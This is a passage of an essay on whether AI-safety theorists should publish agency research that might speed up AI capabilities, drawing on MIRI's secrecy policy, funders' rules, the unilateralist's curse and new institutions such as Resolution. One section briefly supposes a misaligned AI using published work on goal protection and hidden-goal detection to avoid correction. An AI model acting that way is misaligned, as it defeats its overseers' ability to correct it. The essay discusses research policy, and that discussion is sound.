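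The same document also rules out purely conceptual work with no plausible path to real technology, and simple games with no credible way to extend the results to realistic AI agents. Much of the theory of agency would fail these tests. The call therefore leaves a fairly narrow range of theory between work too close to product improvement and work too far from practice.

In 2023 the US National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy offered $20 million for research on safe machine-learning systems. NSF's call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), excluded projects that would increase safety mainly by improving standard measures of performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. A reader of the call pointed out that this is much narrower than excluding research that helps capabilities. The rule excludes a proposal to make a self-driving car safer just by making it better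 at recognizing everything, but it allows research that produces a new insight into how models work, even if the insight turns out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety. It would also allow work on a theorem that improves no test score today.

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which makes grants for work on the dangers of AI, comes closest to counting the harm in the adjusted rule. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, fund managers try to screen out grants with a high enough chance of serious harm, and they are especially concerned about work that could significantly speed up AI progress. One manager studies each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others can then add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

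Negative scores let a manager mark a grant as worse than no grant more clearly than a scale from 0 to 10 would. But averaging the scores can hide one manager's well-founded worry. If four managers gave a proposal 5 and a fifth, who knew the subject well, gave it −5, the average would be 3, and the proposal would pass any threshold below that. In a field this small, perhaps only one manager could see how a company might use a theorem. The fund could reduce this risk by sending any proposal with a strongly negative score to an outside expert before deciding.

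## Publishing openly, selectively or not at all

Even a carefully chosen project can produce a theorem that would help someone build a more capable AI system. The researchers then have to decide whether to publish it, show it to a few people or keep it to themselves. MIRI chose to keep research secret in 2018, and two years later its leaders gave up on most of that research. Other groups have since been more open, though few would publish everything.

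### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. AI researchers at the time routinely posted their papers online. Axios, in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), called MIRI's policy the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about dangerous research.

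The policy mainly protected a program that MIRI had begun in 2017. Its researchers hoped to replace gradient descent, the usual training method, with a new kind of optimization that people could understand and direct from the start. They wanted it to be as widely applicable as gradient descent, though they weren't trying to make it faster or cheaper. Any method that general would interest AI companies, so the program had more potential for spillovers than logical induction did.

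Soares gave several reasons for the policy. One was that nobody can tell early on what an insight about optimization will lead to, and it may take five or ten years to find out. MIRI could always publish a secret later, when it knew more, or share it only with groups it trusted.

Another reason for the policy was that MIRI's staff had noticed themselves avoiding promising ideas when they hadn't yet worked out whether the ideas might help capabilities. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside without a long process. Under the new policy, researchers could discuss an idea with colleagues and worry about the danger only when someone wanted to publish it. The evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own impressions, but people plausibly have fewer ideas when they have to check each one for safety first.

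Secrecy would also save time. Soares compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's notebooks on electricity and magnetism, hundreds of pages that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could skip the notebooks and wait for the equations. Few people outside MIRI wanted its rough notes either, and Soares kept meeting readers of its papers who had misunderstood the work's purpose.

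MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to find and judge new researchers, get criticism from outsiders and persuade donors that its work was worth supporting. MIRI would also do less to help other people working on the same problems, and keeping secrets would take administrative effort and cause some social awkwardness. Soares hoped to offset some of the damage to hiring and wasn't very worried about slowing down outsiders, but he expected to face the other problems in full. He still thought the policy would speed up MIRI's research overall.

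### How the closed research turned out

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". It had moved too slowly given how soon he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, thought powerful AI might arrive, and neither had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares didn't know whether MIRI had done the work badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

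Secrecy could have contributed to two of the problems he lists, though he doesn't list secrecy itself. An outsider who saw the theory might have found a flaw in it or suggested a better way to test it. But the subject would have been hard even with outside criticism, and an attempt to replace the basis of modern AI was always likely to fail. MIRI ran the program only once, under one policy, so there is no open version to compare it with.

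MIRI's public work from the same period is an imperfect substitute for its closed program because the two differed in more than secrecy. The closed program involved much more engineering and aimed at something closer to a working system, which is partly why MIRI kept it private. In 2020, MIRI considered its most interesting public work to be infra-Bayesianism and Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a framework in which the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on how one divides up the world. Researchers are still developing infra-Bayesianism, so at least one open theory has outlasted the closed program.

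The predicted loss of funding was slow to appear, if it appeared at all. MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, and skipped its winter fundraiser partly because support had been so strong. This support may have depended on a reputation MIRI had earned through published work. Participants in an online discussion attributed an earlier donation from Open Philanthropy to the logical induction paper. A new group with no published work could not expect the same trust.

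It is easier to see how not publishing hurts other researchers. *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* complains that for some subjects, nobody really knows what MIRI tried, what failed or why. Someone could spend years on an approach that MIRI has already abandoned. Publishing failures would prevent this, and a failed idea seems safer to publish than a successful one. But it isn't always safe, because an optimizer designed to be transparent might fail at that and still contain a trick that improves ordinary training.

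The outcome also doesn't show that secrecy prevented any harm, because the program may have produced nothing that a company could have used. Secrecy helps only when a result turns out to be useful to the wrong people, but a closed institute goes without outside criticism from the start.

In 2023 MIRI changed course again and ranked policy and public communication above research. Soares had written in 2018 that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone and only wanted to solve the technical problem. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, explained in 2024 that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that the public and policymakers had taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Neither of Bourgon's reasons concerns publication, so the change is not evidence for or against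 secrecy.

### Leake's call for silence

In 2023, Timaeus took a middle position by deciding project by project whether to publish, rather than publishing by default. This avoids most of the drawbacks of secrecy when a project looks harmless. But it depends on the judgment of people who want to publish, and on their noticing when a project is no longer harmless.

In 2024 Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, urged people to stop publishing ideas about AI almost entirely. Leake argued that nearly any insight about AI is useful both to people building superintelligence and to people trying to align it, and that the builders are far more numerous and have far more money. Leake added that alignment researchers might need published insights less, if people who see the danger are better on average at working out what they need. Leake rejected the argument that an idea is safe to discuss because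 it is already public or because its effect would be tiny, since even a small push in the wrong direction makes things worse. Leake knew of no good system for sharing such research privately, and suggested that people without one keep their ideas to themselves.

However, when a reader asked which alignment research was good to publish, Leake's examples included decision theory, embedded agency and infra-Bayesianism. These were mostly about what goal to give an AI system, rather than how to make it pursue a goal. Leake thought some of them could still backfire as RLHF had, and another reader objected that any work on agency would help capabilities a little. Still, Leake called for near-total silence but exempted much of the theory of agency, which MIRI and Kosoy had treated more cautiously.

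Many of the replies were critical. One critic wrote that people can't do their best thinking "under the conditions of paranoid secrecy". MIRI's staff had reported that they thought better when they kept their research private, but they could still discuss it with colleagues, which someone working alone couldn't do if they followed Leake's advice.

Another critic argued that ideas by themselves are worth little to AI companies. Researchers there already have more ideas than they can test and ignore most suggestions from outsiders, but they lack evidence about which ideas work. If so, a theorem is less dangerous than an experiment showing that it is useful, since a proof shows only that the theorem is true.

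A third reply was based on the relative sizes of the two fields. If ten people work on capabilities for every one who works on safety, moving all the safety researchers to capabilities would speed up capabilities by about 10%. The accidental help they give by publishing should be much smaller. If not publishing made safety research half as fast, it would probably do more harm than good. Leake answered that RLHF had helped capabilities out of proportion to the number of people who worked on it.

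*The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* borrows a similar model from Christiano and adapts it to single publications. In Christiano's version, A is the number of safety researchers divided by the number of AI researchers. B is the amount by which their safety work speeds up capabilities, as a share of what they could achieve by working on capabilities directly. C is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety by a month. The harm done per unit of safety benefit is then:

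$$\frac{\text{harm}}{\text{benefit}}=A\times B\times C$$

Christiano guessed that B was 10%, that C was 10, and that A was 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines safety research. If A is 10%, the harm is a tenth of the benefit.

For theory of agency, A could be close to one, because safety researchers do so much of the work themselves. But C should be smaller, because the subject probably matters less to capabilities than to safety. Suppose it makes up 1% of the remaining work on capabilities and 10% of the remaining work on safety. C then falls from 10 to 1, and the harm is again a tenth of the benefit. If the subject mattered equally to both, C would stay at 10 and publishing would have no net benefit.

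"The Security Mindset" at first used the model to argue for caution, but a note added later withdrew much of the argument. The author had been too new to the field to judge what was dangerous, and the fear of helping capabilities had slowed their own progress. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, had commented that newcomers greatly overestimate the harm of publishing, and that the anxiety makes some of them leave. A second commenter, though quite worried about spillovers in general, agreed and was more concerned about experienced researchers who had already made progress on the main problems of building general AI.

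### Publishing by default, with a review

Resolution said in 2026 that its default would be to publish "openly and at a fast pace, subject to dual-use review", which is a check before publication of whether a result would help capabilities too much. MIRI's researchers had to make a case for releasing a result, whereas Resolution would publish it unless someone made a case for holding it back. The default matters because most theorems have no obvious effect on either safety or capabilities, so there may be no strong case either way.

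Resolution's main argument for openness is that partial successes in different fields can complete each other. For example, singular learning theory might show when in training to intervene, while a theory of how people can supervise AI might show what to change. Resolution wants to bring many of these fields together in one organization, but also to work with outside groups. If separate groups exchanged ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have time for about six exchanges.

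It also expects some of its most important results to reveal obstacles, such as evidence that a popular approach to alignment can't work. It has stayed independent of AI companies partly so that it can publicize such results loudly. They need to be public because a warning works only if it reaches the people who are about to make the mistake.

The announcement doesn't explain who will carry out the review or what would count as too much help. These details matter because a reviewer who stops only results with an obvious commercial use would let through nearly all theoretical work on agency, including a theorem that leads to a better training method five years later.

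### Who can use a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a more systematic way to decide what to publish. They wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of the delay borrowed their arguments from computer security, where people who find a flaw in a program usually warn its maker and then publish it.

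Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing software flaws works well because the maker can often fix the flaw within weeks and send the fix to everyone in an automatic update. Other weaknesses are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. There is hardly any defense against the misuse of some knowledge, such as a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge, which doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

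In their framework, the harm from a publication depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, and on whether they can understand and apply it. The benefit depends on the same two factors for defenders, and also on how many more people would look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to get everyone to adopt it.

In an appendix, Shevlane and Dafoe extend their framework from deliberate attackers to people who do harm through carelessness. This version fits capabilities spillovers better, because nobody uses a theorem about agents to attack anyone. The careless users are developers who would use the theorem to build a more powerful system without making it safe, and the defenders are people, often at the same companies, who would use it for safety.

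| Question | Flaw in a program | Theorem about agents |
|---|---|---|
| Would careless or hostile people find it anyway? | Often | Seldom so far, but AI makes it more likely |
| Can they use it? | Often at once | Only after someone turns it into a method |
| Does it help defenders find a solution? | Usually, within weeks | Perhaps, as one step among many |
| How does the solution spread? | Through automatic updates | Each developer has to choose it |

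A theorem therefore takes longer than a software flaw to do either harm or good, and which is greater depends on the theorem. Publishing an efficient algorithm for infra-Bayesianism would do more harm than good, because companies could use it fairly soon, probably wouldn't have found it themselves, and could ignore the safety guarantees it was meant to support. A proof that a common training method can't rule out hidden goals would be worth publishing, because it gives nobody anything to build and developers can respond to it only if they know about it.

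Shevlane and Dafoe add that a publication makes the most difference to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. For most theory of agency, these are highly skilled engineers at AI companies who have never had a reason to think about questions such as how an agent should reason about itself.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common excuse for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. If 20 groups reason this way, each publishes because it expects one of the other 19 to. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice in a crowded field, but it matters less in theory of agency, where often no other group is about to publish.

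Their advice to judge a whole line of research rather than a single paper is more useful here. Some people thought GPT-2 was harmless because nobody could easily control what it wrote about, but other researchers soon began to solve that problem. Similarly, a reviewer who saw only Wang and Murfet's first experiments on patterning, with a three-million-parameter model, might have called them harmless. The method soon worked on a reward model 3,000 times as large. This supports Timaeus's practice of deciding project by project, provided it reconsiders each decision as the project grows.

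### When the most optimistic researcher decides

One group's decision to withhold a result achieves little if another group has the same result and publishes it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that harmful publications are more likely when several groups can each decide to publish, even if they all mean well.

Suppose five researchers know a theorem, and publishing it would do slightly more harm than good, for a true value of −1. None of them knows this value, so they estimate it, at −2.1, −1.5, −1.2, −0.6 and +0.4. The average estimate is correct, and four of the five researchers keep quiet. The fifth thinks publication would do good and posts the theorem online. Whether the theorem is published depends only on the most optimistic researcher, who is the most likely to have overestimated the value of publishing.

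If p is the chance that any one researcher wrongly thinks publication is good, the chance that at least one of N researchers does so is:

$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, then p, the chance that a given researcher publishes, is about 16%. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four researchers, 58% with five and 97% with 20.

The same problem arises in reverse when any one person can block an action. If all five researchers have to agree before they publish, the most pessimistic one decides, and good results stay secret. This table uses the same assumptions to compare four rules, for a harmful result with a value of −1 and a beneficial one with a value of +1:

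| Rule for five researchers | Chance of publishing the harmful result | Chance of publishing the beneficial result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 58% | Over 99% |
| One chosen person decides | 16% | 84% |
| The majority decides | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone can block publication | Under 1% | 42% |

A majority vote handles both the harmful and the beneficial results well. If every reviewer in a dual-use review had a veto, the review would hold back more than half of the results like the beneficial one. That might be worthwhile if the harmful results did far more damage than the beneficial results did good, but it would sacrifice a lot of beneficial research to avoid mistakes.

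Researchers who can't consult one another can allow for the unilateralist's curse by requiring a larger expected benefit before they publish. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the required benefit for a case in which results are as likely to be good as bad and the errors in researchers' estimates are about as large as the real differences between results. With two researchers, each should publish only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. In the example of the harmful result, a threshold of 1 cuts the chance that at least one of four researchers publishes it from about 50% to 9%.

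The unilateralist's curse is strongest when people's errors are large compared with what is at stake. This describes theory of agency well, since nobody can reliably predict what a theorem will lead to. But the curse also requires several people who could each publish the result. A whole research agenda in this field may have three full-time staff, so there may be only one group able to publish a given result, though every member of that group could still post it.

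The model also assumes that the researchers make independent errors. If all five learned the subject from the same teacher, they may share the teacher's mistakes. A vote among them would then be little more reliable than one researcher's judgment, so a review board should include someone from outside the group.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done much good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that defying the majority may have been good for humanity overall, because so many other pressures push people to conform. But theorists face less pressure to keep quiet, since they build careers by publishing and can post a paper online without asking anyone.

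The physicist Joseph Rotblat made the opposite mistake to Semmelweis's colleagues. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium atoms could cause an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell no one. After war broke out, he feared that Germany was building a bomb and told colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, but by then he could not take the information back.

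An earlier version of Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse*, from 2013, has the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that a researcher can disagree with colleagues and try to persuade them, but should not publish over their objections. The paper also suggests deferring to existing institutions set up for this purpose. For example, after two studies that some people thought would help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers and ask for outside advice about risky ones. Such screening would work less well for theory of agency, because much of it appears on websites and forums where no editor has to approve it.

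### How long a secret lasts

Keeping a theorem secret delays a company only until someone there finds the same theorem or another method that works as well. Outsiders can work out even closely guarded secrets. In the late 1970s, when only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced the mechanism together and published it.

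A theorem that nobody else is looking for could stay secret for years, as logical induction might have if MIRI had not published it. That becomes less likely as AI companies use their own systems to do mathematics.

Secrecy may delay safety researchers for longer than it delays companies. A company that finds the result independently has no duty to announce it, and might use it for a year before anyone outside knew. Safety researchers would then face a new kind of system without having studied the idea behind it. If the group that kept the result secret noticed signs that a company had found it, the group could prevent this by publishing immediately.

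Secrecy also affects people who haven't joined the field yet. After MIRI announced its policy, a student planning a dissertation on agents with limited goals and effects worried about duplicating work MIRI had already done. Another reader pointed out that MIRI's future recruits were probably learning the subject from its old papers. An institute that stops publishing eventually has fewer trained people to hire.

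Mistakes also go unnoticed for longer when research is kept secret. Suppose a theory has a serious flaw, and each careful reader has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one of five colleagues notices it is 41%, and ten more readers from outside would raise that to 79%. A computer can now check the proofs, but not whether the definitions make sense.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in 1989 that secrecy does more harm than good in the long run, even in military technology, and that open societies will end up with better weapons than secretive ones. If he was right, secrecy slows down whoever practices it, so a safety group would have good reason to be open about its research and to hope that AI companies keep theirs secret.

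### When AI systems do the reading

Few engineers read theoretical work on agency, which has helped to keep it harmless, but AI systems can read all of it. In an online discussion of openly released models, one commenter argued that researchers had already published too much, scattering small pieces of dangerous information across thousands of papers. Almost nobody has the time and skill to put the pieces together, but a good enough model could. Reviewing one paper at a time would miss this danger, since each piece may be harmless by itself.

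Future models will also have access to today's papers. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that researchers can reverse a decision to keep something secret but not a decision to publish it. Someone who publishes a theorem in 2026 therefore has to consider what both today's engineers and the AI systems of 2028 could do with it.

Some papers might also help a misaligned AI system avoid correction, such as those on how an agent can protect its goals from being changed or how researchers plan to detect hidden goals. Companies could leave these papers out of their training data, but an AI agent that can search the web might still find them. This concern applies to only a small part of the theory of agency, but for those papers, it is a stronger reason for secrecy than the worry about speeding up companies' AI development.

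AI also changes who gains from a publication. People who could not have turned a theorem into software can now ask an AI agent to do it, so they gain more. The leading companies may gain less, because their systems might find the theorem without the publication.

Using AI also makes it harder to keep secrets. A group that asks a company's model for help with a proof has to send its unpublished ideas to the company's computers. Resolution, which plans to rely heavily on AI for its research, expects to need good security before companies will give it their best models. That security would protect the companies' secrets from outsiders, but not Resolution's ideas from the companies. A group that wanted complete secrecy would have to run a weaker model on its own machines and accept slower progress.

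### Between secrecy and full publication

Complete secrecy makes the most sense for a result that is close to a working method, that nobody else is likely to find soon, and that doesn't need much outside criticism. Few results in the theory of agency meet all three conditions. Those close to a working method tend to be in areas that companies are also researching.

Delaying publication sacrifices less than never publishing, but the delay needs a purpose. In computer security, it gives the software's maker time to fix the flaw. With a theorem there is usually nothing to fix, so waiting six months only postpones publication. A delay could still help if researchers used it to find out how the theorem can be applied. They might have AI agents spend a week trying to turn it into a better training method, and publish if the agents failed. If the agents succeeded, the group would have a dangerous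 result worth keeping secret, but it would also have done the hardest part of the work for anyone who stole it.

Sharing within a trusted group preserves much of the benefit of outside criticism. Wasil and colleagues recommend that AI companies store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped repositories. Theorists could do the same, and the time stamps would let them prove later that they had a result first, so they would lose less by delaying publication. But the group has to stay small. If each member has a 2% chance of leaking a result, a group of 20 has a 33% chance of a leak. It would also be hard to decide whether to include safety researchers at AI companies, who could do the most good with a result but work alongside the people most able to misuse it.

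Researchers can also publish theorems without implementations, as Kosoy does when she declines to discuss practical shortcuts. Other theorists can then check the mathematics and build on it. However, Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis suggests that withholding code mostly holds back less capable users. A leading company can write its own code once it has the main insight, and AI agents are giving everyone else the same ability.

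Someone still has to decide which results need limits on publication. Wasil and colleagues propose that companies set up review boards drawn from their safety and security teams and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before each publication. A small institute could similarly ask whether a result suggests a way to learn faster or plan better, whether a company could test it within a few weeks, and whether anyone outside needs it to avoid a mistake. Most theorems about agents would pass quickly. Any that didn't could go to a few reviewers, at least one of them from another organization, who would decide by majority vote.

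## Where the research should be done

Most theory of agency comes from AI safety nonprofits, universities, government institutes, and the companies that build the most advanced AI. The type of institution affects who can hold back a theorem, how it reaches engineers, and whether its author has any reason to think about side effects.

| Institution | How a result reaches AI developers | Who can stop it | What the institution rewards |
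|---|---|---|---|
| Safety nonprofit | Papers, advice to companies, staff who change jobs | Its leaders or reviewers | Work that funders see as progress on safety |
| University | Papers, students who take jobs in industry | Usually only the authors | Original, well-cited papers |
| Government institute | Advice to companies and other governments, sometimes regulation | Officials and ministers | Work that helps the government |
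| AI company | Conversations with colleagues | Managers | Better products and fewer failures |

### Universities

University theorists have the most freedom to publish. When Schapire proved his boosting theorem at MIT, nobody was responsible for asking whether it would make machines more capable, and at most universities nobody would be today.

In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, three researchers discussed whether their subject should become an ordinary academic field. One thought alignment was using only a tiny fraction of the world's scientific talent. Another suggested sending junior alignment researchers to work as assistants to established scientists in subjects such as information theory, to look for connections neither would find alone.

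The speakers also saw a risk in this. Academics like problems that suit the methods they have spent years learning, so a scientist who came for the mathematics might "run off doing capability work", or relabel a favorite subject as alignment. A reader replied that the field should be more like climate science. People may become climate scientists to limit the harm from warming, but their daily work is just trying to understand the climate, and a journal wouldn't reject a good paper for not helping to cut emissions.

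Running this research as an ordinary academic field is probably a good way to produce theory. But a better model of goals might help someone build a more powerful AI. Climate science doesn't have this problem, because a better model of clouds doesn't help anyone warm the planet. An ordinary academic field would have no stage at which anyone checked whether a result could help build more powerful AI. A funder could make such a check a condition of its grants, but theory is cheap, and a tenured professor could carry on without the money.

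### Government institutes

Geoffrey Irving has worked at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind, and was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute before he helped found Resolution. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, that a government institute is close to policymakers and national security agencies. He said foreign governments are also more likely to listen to it, because governments sometimes listen only to other governments. The institute could present findings from small nonprofits alongside its own, and foreign officials took them more seriously than if the nonprofits had presented them alone.

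Irving thinks the training methods that work for alignment may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten. Suppose a theorem showed that a company should replace a $1 billion training run with a safer one costing $5 billion. The company would be reluctant to switch while its rivals spent $1 billion. A government could require all of them to use the safer method, or at least give them time to adopt it. Companies would adopt a cheaper training method without government help. A government institute therefore does more for the safety benefits of theory than for its capabilities spillovers.

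However, governments change their minds. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources, describes the removal of Collin Burns from the US government's center for testing AI. Officials were concerned about his previous work at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Work on a theory that takes ten years to develop would have to continue through several such changes.

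Government institutes also struggle to get experienced people. Irving said the UK institute found it much easier to hire talented junior researchers than senior ones. In 2026 it lost several members of its alignment team and Irving, who moved back to the United States for family reasons.

### Resolution

Those researchers joined Timaeus, the nonprofit that works on singular learning theory, to form an organization called Sequent. In *Import AI 461*, Clark described its launch in June 2026. Two weeks after the launch, Irving announced in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that it would be renamed Resolution because a friend's startup was already using the name Sequent. The new name refers to a method of finding proofs in logic and to the resolution of singularities, the theorem that singular learning theory depends on.

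Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, in a field where most theoretical agendas have ten or fewer. Its founders say that no theoretical alignment nonprofit has yet affected how companies train their largest models. If they are right, work at such nonprofits has so far had little effect on those models' safety or capabilities.

The founders considered joining an AI company, where they could have used its models, seen how it trains those models and relied on its security. They stayed outside partly so that they could speak freely about obstacles to alignment. They also thought that safety research at the companies had narrowed to a few approaches, nearly all experimental, and that urgent work on current models would draw theorists away from longer projects. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, also values an outside group that can raise the alarm if a leading company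 does something dangerous.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution should publish obstacles all the time and celebrate them as much as successes. Theorists in some fields already do this. In complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers, some of the best-known results show that whole families of methods can't settle the field's central question, so people from that background are used to getting credit for negative results. A company that finds a flaw in its own training method has more reason to fix it without publicizing it.

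If the research produces good news, Irving hopes to use small experiments or proofs about simplified models to show companies that one training method works and another fails. The companies would then try the better method on their own systems, many details of which outsiders can't see. This route is slow and depends on cooperation. If Resolution published a way to make training cheaper, however, a company could use it with only the paper.

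Even an independent nonprofit may have a financial interest in the companies' success. Resolution starts with one funder, Coefficient Giving, but its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* anticipates an "enormous influx" of donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from the wealth created when Anthropic sells shares to the public. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock-market listings. A nonprofit that persuaded governments to halt AI development would make many of its potential donors poorer. Resolution may still speak out, but this makes it less independent than it looks.

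### Theorems as club goods

In 1965 the economist James Buchanan described goods that a group can share while keeping everyone else out, such as a private swimming pool. Economists call them club goods. Members share the cost, but each new member makes the pool more crowded.

Suppose a pool costs $10,000 a year, and each member makes it $1 a year less pleasant for every member. With N members, the yearly cost to each one, in money and crowding, is:

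$$\frac{10{,}000}{N}+N$$

Each member's total cost is lowest with 100 members, who each pay $100 and put up with $100 worth of crowding. With 50 or 200 members, the total rises from $200 to $250.

A published theorem is a public good, but one that an institution keeps secret is something like a club good, as MIRI's results were after 2018. Reading a theorem doesn't use it up, but each new member of the club might leak it. The best number of members therefore depends on how much harm a leak would do and how much good each member could do with the theorem.

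Resolution plans to publish most of its work, so its theorems should mostly stay public, but its tools may not. Companies now keep some of their strongest models from the public for long periods. They may refuse to share them with outside groups that lack good security, or be unable to if somebody else has a say in who gets access. Resolution would like to give other nonprofits its software for automating research, but says it isn't clear how this would fit with the security it needs. Groups with access to these tools could then do theory much faster than anyone else.

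A closed institution can keep a theorem to its members, but it can't limit the safety benefits to them, because a dangerous AI that escapes human control threatens everyone. The theorem makes members safer only if the people who build AI use it, and those are the people the institution has the most reason to exclude.

Suppose five companies are each about to build a superintelligent system. Each has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, which a secret theorem would reduce to 2%:

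| Companies that have the theorem | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 41% |
| One | 36% |
| Four | 17% |
| All five | 10% |

Admitting only one of the five companies to the safety club helps only a little, because the club remains exposed to whatever the other four build. The full benefit requires admitting all five, but their engineers are the people most able to use the theorem to build something more powerful.

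The club could instead give companies instructions, such as a test to run or a training method to avoid, without explaining the theory behind them. Patients often follow a doctor's advice this way. But a company would have to trust the club enough to follow a costly instruction that it couldn't check, and its researchers might be able to work out the theory from the instruction.

### The new agent foundations team

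Resolution's agent foundations team includes Gillen, Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. They want to continue the work that MIRI's agent foundations researchers began, and plan to recruit more experienced people before taking on interns and junior staff.

One of their first projects is about concepts and builds on Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which is about how to organize information into pieces that are easy to find and reuse. A second is about trust and legitimacy, including when an agent has good reason to trust another agent or a later version of itself. A third is a search for better foundations for game theory. The project on concepts is the closest to a theory of learning, so judging by boosting and muP, it is the most likely to interest developers.

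Gillen was more worried about the rest of the organization. Resolution wants AI systems to do much of its alignment research. Before he joined, he feared that this might lead Resolution to do research that improved AI capabilities and left people with less time. His best guess is that it will only make the best use of existing models, and will avoid automation research that could make AI more capable in general. He adds that joining doesn't mean he endorses everything else Resolution does.

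Resolution's launch announcement partly supports his guess. Resolution expects much of the work to be mundane, such as writing instructions for coding agents and having one company's model check the work of another's. But two of its plans go beyond using existing models well. It plans to collect data from expert researchers so that models can develop better research taste, meaning a sense of which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing. AI companies would like their models to have this too. Resolution also hopes to work with companies on making models better at kinds of alignment research that the companies neglect.

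Another researcher makes the same criticism more strongly, arguing that a system able to automate alignment research would be very similar to one that automates capabilities research. He had a reason to be critical, because Resolution had offered him a job and then withdrawn the offer over his political posts. But he says he shared his concerns in writing during the interviews, and Gillen, who did join Resolution, began with a similar worry.

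The AI companies already spend far more than Resolution on automating research, so Resolution's software may add little to theirs. The data on research taste could matter more, because they would come from experts the companies don't employ. It would be sensible to keep these data out of the companies' training, but that would be hard if the experts used the companies' models for this work.

Gillen wrote that Resolution planned to publish some of its future discussions about this. None appears to have come out by early December 2026. They would be most useful if they covered borderline cases, such as a tool that helps any model find mistakes in its own reasoning.

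### Theory inside AI companies

Irving told 80,000 Hours that the leading companies do hardly any theory of alignment. He said they used to dismiss it and now say they want to do it, but still don't. He thinks this is because they have learned from decades of machine learning that experiments work. Theoretical research on agency usually requires neither the newest models nor a lot of computing power. When OpenAI announced its contribution to the Alignment Project, it said that companies like itself are best placed to do the alignment research that requires both.

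Google DeepMind is an exception. Most of the researchers behind *Discovering Agents* worked there. In 2024 two of them, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, published *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that an agent that keeps making nearly the best decisions, however its surroundings change, must have learned roughly what causes what.

A robot that waters a garden might learn to skip a day whenever the pavement is wet, because rain wets both the pavement and the plants. If someone hoses down the pavement, this robot will let the plants go dry. A robot that copes with the hose, and with every other such change, has to know that rain waters plants and wet pavement doesn't. Richens and Everitt's proof also shows how to reconstruct such a robot's knowledge of causes by watching how its decisions change in different situations.

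A safety researcher could use this idea to find out what a system has learned without looking inside it. A developer could instead conclude that an agent has to learn about causes to be reliable in unfamiliar situations, so its training should teach it about them. The theorem doesn't provide a training method, and it has had no visible effect on Google's products. But anyone at Google who wanted to turn it into a method could ask the people who proved it for help.

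Publication let other companies and outside safety researchers use the theorem too. Google might not always allow publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and could delay papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic. Such a delay protects the company's lead over its rivals. It may slow the spread of a capabilities spillover, but the company can still use the result immediately. Unlike a closed nonprofit, which keeps its theorem from every builder of AI, a closed company can build with its theorem while withholding it from everyone else, including outside researchers who might have noticed a danger.

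Ideas can also spread within a company without a published paper. Irving recalled that in 2018, while working on alignment at OpenAI, he came to think that language models combined with reinforcement learning could lead all the way to human-level AI. Christiano was already designing alignment methods in which models reasoned in words. Irving promised Dario Amodei, then a colleague, a document called "Language is enough to get to AGI", and wrote it in early 2019. Irving says that others at OpenAI were thinking along the same lines, so the document may have changed nothing. But an argument that grew partly out of alignment research reached Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive, because the two men worked in the same place.

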